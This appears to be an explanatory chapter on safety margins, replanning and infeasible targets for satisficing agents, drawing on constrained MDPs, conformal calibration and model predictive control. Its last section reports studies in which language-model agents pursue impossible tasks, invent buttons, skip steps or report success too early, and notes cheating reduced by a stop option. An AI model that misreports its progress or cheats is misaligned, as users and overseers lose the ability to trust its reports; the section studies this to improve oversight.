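The amount of data needed for a reliable margin depends on how close the target is to the edge of what is feasible. Researchers have studied this for constrained Markov decision processes, where an agent maximizes a reward while keeping a second expected total above or below a limit. The agent can violate the limit slightly under relaxed feasibility, but not at all under strict feasibility.

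The difficulty of the strict case depends on the Slater constant ζ, the largest amount by which any policy can exceed the requirement. The harvest agent can collect at most 12, so ζ is 3 if it must collect at least 9 and 0.5 if it must collect at least 11.5.

Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, give bounds for an agent that learns by acting. Write S for the number of states, A for the number of actions, H for the number of steps in an episode, and g for the expected reward the agent may lose compared with the best permissible policy. In the relaxed case, g is also the violation allowed. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the agent needs

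- SAH³/g² episodes for relaxed feasibility
- SAH⁵/(g²ζ²) episodes for strict feasibility.

Raising the harvest requirement from 9 to 11.5 divides ζ by 6, which multiplies the value of the second formula by 36 and leaves the first unchanged.

The factor 1/ζ² comes from the margin. To allow for estimation errors, the agent aims for a requirement that is stricter by Δ. It can meet this by following the safest policy, which exceeds the original requirement by ζ, in a share Δ/ζ of episodes and the best permissible policy in the rest. If the total reward lies between 0 and 1, this reduces the average reward by at most Δ/ζ. The agent may lose only g, so Δ can be at most gζ. Its estimation errors must be smaller than this margin, and the number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the permitted error.

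*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2025) uses a margin of this same form, gζ/32, for tasks judged by their long-run average. With g = 0.1 and ζ = 0.2, the margin is about 0.0006 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper also proves that no algorithm can avoid the factor 1/ζ² in the hardest cases. Its algorithm draws data from a simulator that can start in any state, and the guarantee requires a bound on how much the returns vary.

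Both algorithms need the designer to supply ζ, but ζ depends on the limits of what the agent can achieve, which the designer is unsure about. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) notes that we do not know in advance which stricter requirements are still feasible, so we first have to compute how far the requirements can be tightened. For a requirement of 9, a harvest agent that puts its maximum at 18 would estimate ζ at 9 instead of 3. It might then add a margin of 4 and aim for 13, which no policy can reach.

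We can treat each end of a two-sided aspiration as a separate requirement. If the return must lie between 8.5 and 9.5, a policy can clear both limits by at most 0.5, so ζ is 0.5 even though 9 lies well inside the feasible interval. For a target of exactly 9, ζ is 0 and the strict bound becomes infinite. We can therefore expect an agent that learns from samples to meet an exact target only approximately.

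### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration sets a margin from past errors, without a model of how they arise. The designer has the agent predict its return in n episodes and records how far off each prediction was. They sort the errors from smallest to largest and use the one in position (n + 1) × 0.95, rounded up, as the margin. The error in a new episode then has at least a 95% chance of falling within the margin. The method needs at least 19 episodes for this level of confidence, and with exactly 19 the margin is the largest error. With 99 episodes, it is the 95th smallest.

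This takes far fewer episodes than the 1,063 rollouts above, but the guarantee covers the return of a single new episode, not the expected return. The probability is also an average over all the situations that might arise, so the margin may be too small in some states and too large in others.

The method assumes that the new episode comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones. If the designer uses aspirations of 3 to calibrate the harvest agent that expects a yield of x, the agent returns 2 each time under rescaling, so the margin is 1. With an aspiration of 9, the agent falls short by 3, more than the margin allows. Changing the agent's intervals after calibration can also invalidate the margin, because the agent will then act differently.

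When engineers apply the method to a learned reachable set, they typically enlarge the set until it contains 95% of the observed outcomes. This is sensible for avoiding collisions, where the set should include everywhere a vehicle might go. A target-seeking agent instead needs a set that includes only returns it can deliver, so the designer should calibrate the difference between the aspiration and the actual return, and use the result to shrink the interval.

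### The cautious satisficer

A margin can make a satisficer work harder than its target requires. Suppose the target is an expected return of at least 9, and the satisficer allows for its estimates being up to 3 too high. It must then aim for an estimated return of 12. If its estimates are correct, this means full effort in all six rounds.

The more uncertain the agent is, the harder it works. With an uncertainty of 1, it aims for 10 and uses an effort of 2.5. With an uncertainty of 2, it aims for 11 and uses an effort of 2.75. Asking a satisficer with a modest original requirement to be careful about its estimates may therefore turn it into a maximizer.

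A cautious agent has less reason to aim for the top of its target range when the range has an upper limit as well as a lower one, so it aims nearer the middle. If its return should lie between 4 and 12 and its estimate may be wrong by up to 3 in either direction, it can safely aim for anything from 7 to 9. If the range is only 8 to 10, no aim guarantees a return within it, but aiming for 9 keeps the largest possible miss to 2.

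Dima and colleagues treat a satisficer as an agent whose aspiration is an interval that extends to the highest achievable return. Their algorithm shrinks the aspiration during the episode, so later intervals may end below the maximum. The agent can then avoid maximizing in more situations than an ordinary satisficer would. In the harvest task, its aspiration would start as [9, 12], but a margin of 3 leaves only the point 12, so the agent has to maximize from the first round.

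### Moderate reference policies

A designer can limit the damage by choosing a less extreme policy for the top of the interval, as Dumas suggested. Suppose the highest reference policy for the harvest task makes an effort of 2.5 in every round, and the agent may not exceed this effort. The true interval is then [0, 10]. An error can still make the agent clip its aspiration to the top and stay there, but the agent then follows a policy that returns 10 instead of 12.

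The table shows what happens to an aspiration of 9 if the agent clips when necessary and uses the rescaling update.

| Yield the agent expects | Return with efforts up to 3 | Return with efforts up to 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| x/3 | 12 | 10 |
| 2x/3 (correct) | 9 | 9 |
| x | 6 | 6 |

The cap reduces the excess from 3 to 1 when the agent underestimates its yield. It does not help when the agent overestimates its yield, because the agent then works too little. The cap also helps the cautious satisficer, which still aims for 12, by limiting its effort to 2.5.

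In return, the agent gives up some slack and the targets between 10 and 12. With an aspiration of 9, it can no longer rest in the first round and must start with an effort of at least 1, because five rounds at an effort of 2.5 yield only 8.33.

Unlike a margin, the cap applies to the action and not to the estimated return, so it holds however wrong the agent's value estimates are. But the designer has to know which actions are extreme. This is easy when effort is a single number. If the agent could also enter a false harvest in its records, a cap on effort would not prevent that.

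## Replanning, and what to do when a target proves infeasible

An agent can also correct its course during the episode by replanning, which means working out its next action afresh after every step. Replanning can update three different things:

- the state, such as the number of rounds left and the amount already collected
- the estimates of what the agent's actions return
- the aspiration, if the original target turns out to be unsuitable.

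An agent that updates only the state and keeps its target fixed follows the subtraction update. One example is the harvest agent that expects a yield of x and aims for 9. It replans this way before every round, but still raises its effort from 1.5 to 3 and finishes with only 8, because every new plan uses the same wrong yield.

### Relearning the yield

Now suppose the agent updates its estimates as well. In the first round it makes an effort of 1.5, expects 1.5 and gets 1. Since the yield is proportional to effort and nothing is random, the agent can work out the true yield from this one result. It still needs 8, and it now knows that the remaining five rounds can bring in at most 10. It makes an effort of 2.4 in each of them and finishes with exactly 9.

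If the agent relearns later, it has to work harder afterwards, and after the fourth round it can no longer reach the target.

| Agent relearns after round | Still needed | Still possible | Effort afterwards | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.00 | 10 | 2.40 | 9 |
| 2 | 6.93 | 8 | 2.60 | 9 |
| 3 | 5.78 | 6 | 2.89 | 9 |
| 4 | 4.49 | 4 | 3 | 8.5 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 2 | 3 | 8.0 |

An agent that uses the rescaling update must also carry the right aspiration into the next round. With the corrected yield, the interval for its first action is [1, 11], and the aspiration of 9 lies 0.8 of the way up. The same position in the next interval, [0, 10], is 8, so the agent finishes with 9. If it had already passed on an aspiration of 7.5 before it relearned the yield, it would finish with 8.5. If it remembered only its old relative position of 0.5, its aspiration in [0, 10] would drop to 5 and it would finish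 with 6, as if it had learned nothing. To benefit fully from the correction, the agent needs a record of its original target and of what it has received.

Random variation in yields makes relearning riskier. Suppose each yield has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the first effort of 1.5 happens to bring in 0.5 instead of 1. An agent that trusts this result completely will estimate the yield as x/3. It still needs 8.5 but believes that five rounds can bring in only 5, so it gives up on a target it could have met. It would do better to combine the new result with its earlier estimate and to wait for more evidence before making a change it can't undo.

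Resetting the aspiration from the tally also has a drawback: when outcomes are random, subtraction can make the agent miss its target on average, even with perfect estimates. It therefore makes sense to rescale the aspiration while results stay within the expected range, and to reset it from the original target and the tally only when the estimates have changed.

### When the target is out of reach

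With an aspiration of 15, relearning shows that the target is infeasible. The agent makes an effort of 2.5 in the first round and gets 1.7. It still needs 13.3, but it can collect at most 10 more. What it does next depends on its fallback rule.

| Fallback rule | Effort in the other five rounds | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Clip the aspiration to the nearest feasible value | 3 | 11.7 |
| Keep the relative position of 5/6 | 2.5 | 10 |
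| Stop and report | 0 | 1.7 |

Each rule suits a different purpose. If the harvest is food and every unit helps, 11.7 is the best result. If full effort strains the machine, the user may prefer 10, although it is unclear why someone who asked for 15 would care about the fraction 5/6. If the user needed 15 to fill a container that ships only when full, 11.7 is no more useful than 1.7 and takes seven times the effort.

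The agent can't tell from the number 15 which of these cases it is in, but the person who set the target usually knows, so the agent should ask them when possible. A useful report would include three facts: the yield is two thirds of what the agent expected, the agent has collected 1.7, and it can finish anywhere between 1.7 and 11.7. The agent also needs a default action while it waits for an answer, because each idle round lowers the highest possible total by 2, whereas a round at an effort of 2.5 lowers it by only 0.3.

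If nobody is available to answer when a target proves infeasible, the designer should choose the agent's rule in advance. Otherwise the rule may be set by accident, through code that was added only to keep a number within its range. This matters most for clipping, because an agent that clips its target to the top of its interval and then rescales will maximize for the rest of the episode.

Reporting also does the least harm when the agent is wrong about whether the target is feasible. If the agent that expects a yield of x/3 reports that 9 is infeasible, someone loses a little time checking, whereas clipping and rescaling would bring in 12. Giving an agent the option to stop can also reduce cheating, as it did for GPT-5 in the experiments by Zhong and colleagues.

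The user can avoid some of these decisions by asking for a range. Suppose the user asks for anything between 10 and 15. After the first round, the agent needs another 8.3 to 13.3 and can collect up to 10, so any constant effort from 2.5 to 3 will still satisfy the request. With a range, the agent knows in advance which shortfalls the user will accept. The range has to be wide enough, though. A request for 12 to 15 would be out of reach here.

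A range helps less if the agent has already narrowed it when it discovers the error. Under the schedule that Dima and colleagues suggest, a range 5 units wide would shrink to at most 1.7 units after four of six rounds. An agent that finds a mistake in its estimates should therefore return to the user's original range and subtract what it has collected.

### How long it takes to notice

An agent can only relearn if it notices that something is wrong. The obvious test is to compare the gains it receives with the gains it predicted. Suppose its predictions are too high by b per round on average, and the gains vary randomly with a standard deviation of σ. After n rounds, the average difference has a standard error of σ/√n. It reaches two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously, when

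n = (2σ/b)².

If the bias is half of the noise's standard deviation, the expected average difference reaches the threshold of two standard errors after 16 rounds. Even then, the agent has only an even chance of crossing the threshold, and it needs about 33 rounds to raise the chance to 80%. A six-round episode is too short to reveal such a bias reliably, because the expected average difference is only about 1.2 standard errors and exceeds two in about 22% of episodes. Testing after each of the six rounds, rather than once at the end, also raises the false alarm rate from about 5% to about 14% of episodes without a bias.

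The harvest agent can detect its error faster when it works harder, because an effort of x yields x/3 less than predicted. The table assumes that each yield varies with a standard deviation of 1.

| Effort per round | Average shortfall per round | Rounds to reach two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never |
| 1 | 0.33 | 36 |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 16 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 9 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 4 |

An agent that puts off its work gets no information about the yield while it rests. One that works moderately from the start learns something in every round, but with this much noise it won't learn enough by the third round, which is its last chance to save a target of 9.

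A designer can overcome this by pooling comparisons across episodes. Three episodes of six rounds give 18 comparisons, enough to reach two standard errors on average if the error is the same in every episode. For a task that occurs only once, the designer has to rely on testing beforehand or on a margin.

When actions also affect later opportunities, comparing gains isn't enough, so the agent should test its local residuals instead. Even this test can reveal an error too late. If the agent estimates the yield correctly for the first five rounds and overestimates it only for the sixth, every residual is zero until the episode is almost over.

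#### Cheap warning signs

Some signs of trouble are very easy to record. The designer can log the agent's relative position λ, its effort, the sign of each residual, and every time the agent clips its aspiration. The table shows which of these would have given a warning in three earlier runs of the harvest task, all with a target of 9 and no noise.

| Sign | Expects x, subtracts | Expects x, rescales | Expects x/3, clips and rescales |
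|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping | none | none | at the start |
| λ near 0 or 1 | only in the last round | no, stays at 0.5 | yes, stays at 1 |
| Effort rises over the episode | yes, from 1.5 to 3 | no | no |
| Residuals all have one sign | yes, positive | yes, positive | yes, negative at the top |

Only the residuals give a warning in all three runs. If the errors were noise, equally likely to be positive or negative, six in a row would have the same sign in about 3% of episodes. With a bias of half a standard deviation, all six have the sign of the bias in about 11% of episodes, so the sign test is easy to run but usually misses a bias of this size.

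The other signs can also appear in an agent whose estimates are correct. Its λ will be 1 if the user asks for the highest feasible return, and its effort will rise if its action rule favours late work, as in Heitzig's apple example. So these signs are good reasons to inspect the estimates, but not to stop the agent automatically.

### Keeping a plan feasible

Control engineers have studied replanning for decades. In model predictive control (MPC), a controller plans a fixed number of steps ahead, carries out the first step, observes the new state and plans again. Every plan must satisfy constraints, such as keeping a robot arm clear of obstacles. The controller is recursively feasible if finding such a plan now guarantees that it can find another at the next step.

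Checking only the planned steps doesn't ensure this, because the arm may end the plan moving too fast to brake before it hits something. Engineers therefore often require the plan to end in a terminal set, where the controller can keep the system within its limits forever. At the next step, the controller can always reuse the rest of its old plan and add a step that stays in the terminal set. This holds only if the model is correct and the terminal set really is controlled invariant.

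This argument fails for the intervals of the harvest agent that expects a yield of x. If the agent's aspiration is at the top of one interval, then even with full effort the aspiration ends up 1 above the top of the next interval.

Even with the correct set, the controller has no room for error at the edge. *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (2021) gives an example in which the terminal set contains every state from which the controller can find a plan, so a slight disturbance at the edge can leave the controller without a plan. Similarly, if a target-seeking agent's aspiration is at the top of its interval, a slight disturbance can make the target infeasible.

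Engineers can allow for errors by using a smaller set that remains safe under every error they consider. *Guaranteed Robust Nonlinear MPC via Disturbance Feedback* (2025) proves recursive feasibility for systems whose disturbances and model errors stay within known bounds. *Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Time-Varying Linear Systems* (2024) compares terminal sets for a simulated vehicle. The robust set includes only states that are in the correct set for every possible value of the model's parameters. The controller always found a plan in the simulated runs that used this set, but when it used a set based on the wrong parameters, or no terminal set, some runs reached states from which it could not find one.

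In the harvest task, suppose the designer knows only that full effort yields between 1 and 3 per round. A robust agent would accept a target of at most 1 per remaining round, or 6 at the start. This is another form of safety margin, and it gives up half of what the agent can actually reach.

#### Softened constraints and planned stops

The terminal set is often too hard to calculate exactly, so engineers train a neural network to approximate it. Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Terminal Constraints*, point out that the guarantee then no longer holds, even if the learned set lies entirely inside the largest correct one. A common response is to soften the constraint by letting the plan end outside the set at a high penalty. The controller can then still plan when it can't meet the constraint, which leaves a chance of getting back inside later. But the system may leave the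 set and eventually violate the limits the set was meant to enforce.

Softening is similar to clipping, since both replace an impossible requirement with the closest possible result. A robot that has drifted out of its safe set can sensibly aim to get as close to that set as possible. But when a target-seeking agent's target is too high, the closest possible result is the highest return it can achieve, so the agent tries to maximise its return.

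Lunardi and colleagues propose a planned stop instead. If the controller can't find an acceptable new plan, it follows the last good one and meanwhile calculates how to bring the robot to rest from the point where that plan enters the learned safe set. The robot stays within its limits if the model is correct, if it can come to rest safely from every state in the learned set, and if it can calculate the stopping path in time. This holds even if the learned set is not controlled invariant.

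The researchers tested this on a simulated robot arm, with 400 runs per controller. With a short horizon of 15 steps, almost 70% of the runs without a terminal constraint failed. A controller that had to end every plan at rest never failed, but its control cost was at least 30% above the optimum. With a longer horizon and a safety margin of more than 30% on the learned set, the best method with a planned stop failed in fewer than 2% of runs and added 15–18% to the control cost. When the researchers gave the controllers slightly wrong values for the arm's masses and other inertial properties, failures increased with the size of the error. These methods don't account for model errors, so the researchers had to add margins by hand.

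| Approach | With a correct model | With model errors |
|---|---|---|
| Correct terminal set | Controller always finds another plan | No guarantee |
| Robust terminal set | Controller always finds another plan | Guarantee holds for errors within the assumed bounds |
| Softened constraint | Controller can plan from outside the set, but may violate limits later | Same, and the plan may not work as predicted |
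| Planned stop | Robot stays within limits if it can stop safely and in time | No guarantee without a further margin |

A target-seeking agent could have a planned stop too, but its designer would have to decide what counts as stopping. The harvest agent can rest. An agent halfway through a course of drug treatment may do harm by stopping suddenly, so it needs a policy for ending the treatment and must reserve enough time to carry it out.

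Controllers can also adjust the target itself. In some forms of model predictive control (MPC), every plan has to end at one fixed resting state. Fagiano and Teel (2012), in *On generalized terminal state constraints for model predictive control*, let the controller choose among resting states. It can then find a plan from more starting points without extra computation, and its choice comes arbitrarily close to the best resting state in finite time. The proof relies on a known model, and the designer still decides what makes one resting state better than another.

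### Agents that carry on regardless

Language-model agents often continue with tasks they can't complete. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) took tasks that three models had solved using a fixed set of software tools and removed the tools that all three solutions shared. This produced 1,036 tasks that should have been impossible. Two annotators checked 283 of them and confirmed that 94.7% were impossible.

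The researchers told nine models to first judge whether each task was feasible and to stop if a necessary tool was missing. GPT-5.5 did best but continued on 23.5% of the impossible tasks, while Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest model, continued on 73.9%. Failed attempts used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens as stopping early.

The models did much better when one planned the task and another carried it out. Qwen3.5-122B continued on 57.8% of the impossible tasks when it worked alone, but when it planned for GPT-OSS-120B, the pair continued on only 2.6%. Changing the planner made more difference than changing the model that carried out the plan. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a planner has to list what the task requires before it starts, which exposes a missing tool early.

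These figures need some caution. The comparison of pairs covers only impossible tasks, so a planner that refused everything would score a perfect 0%. The paper also counts how many impossible tasks each model completed correctly, and attributes many of these successes to memorized answers. But for every model, this count equals the number of tasks on which it continued. If both counts were right, no attempt would have failed, yet the researchers counted the tokens used in failed attempts. So we don't know how often continuing led to failure.

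Telling an agent to reflect may not be enough. *Just Do It!?* (2025) tested nine models on 90 computer-use tasks and found that they often pursued goals without regard to feasibility or safety. Prompting them to consider the context or reflect on their actions helped only somewhat. Smaller models seemed safer only because they were less able to carry out the tasks.

An agent may also hide that a task is impossible. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) describes agents that invented buttons, filled in the wrong fields, skipped impossible steps or reported success too early, even when they had evidence that the task was infeasible. Users who rely on agents to stop and report infeasible tasks therefore need an independent way to check the result.

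Noticing a missing tool should be easier than noticing an inflated yield, because the agent can compare the task with its list of tools before acting. The harvest agent can discover its error only from its results. It also has to work out what it can still achieve, while Cheng and colleagues score only whether a model stops. When they examined why the largest Qwen model continued more often with extended reasoning than without it, they found that it tended to suggest other tools the user could try. They count this as a failure to stop, but a user whose target has become infeasible may want such suggestions, as long as the agent waits for an answer before acting on them.
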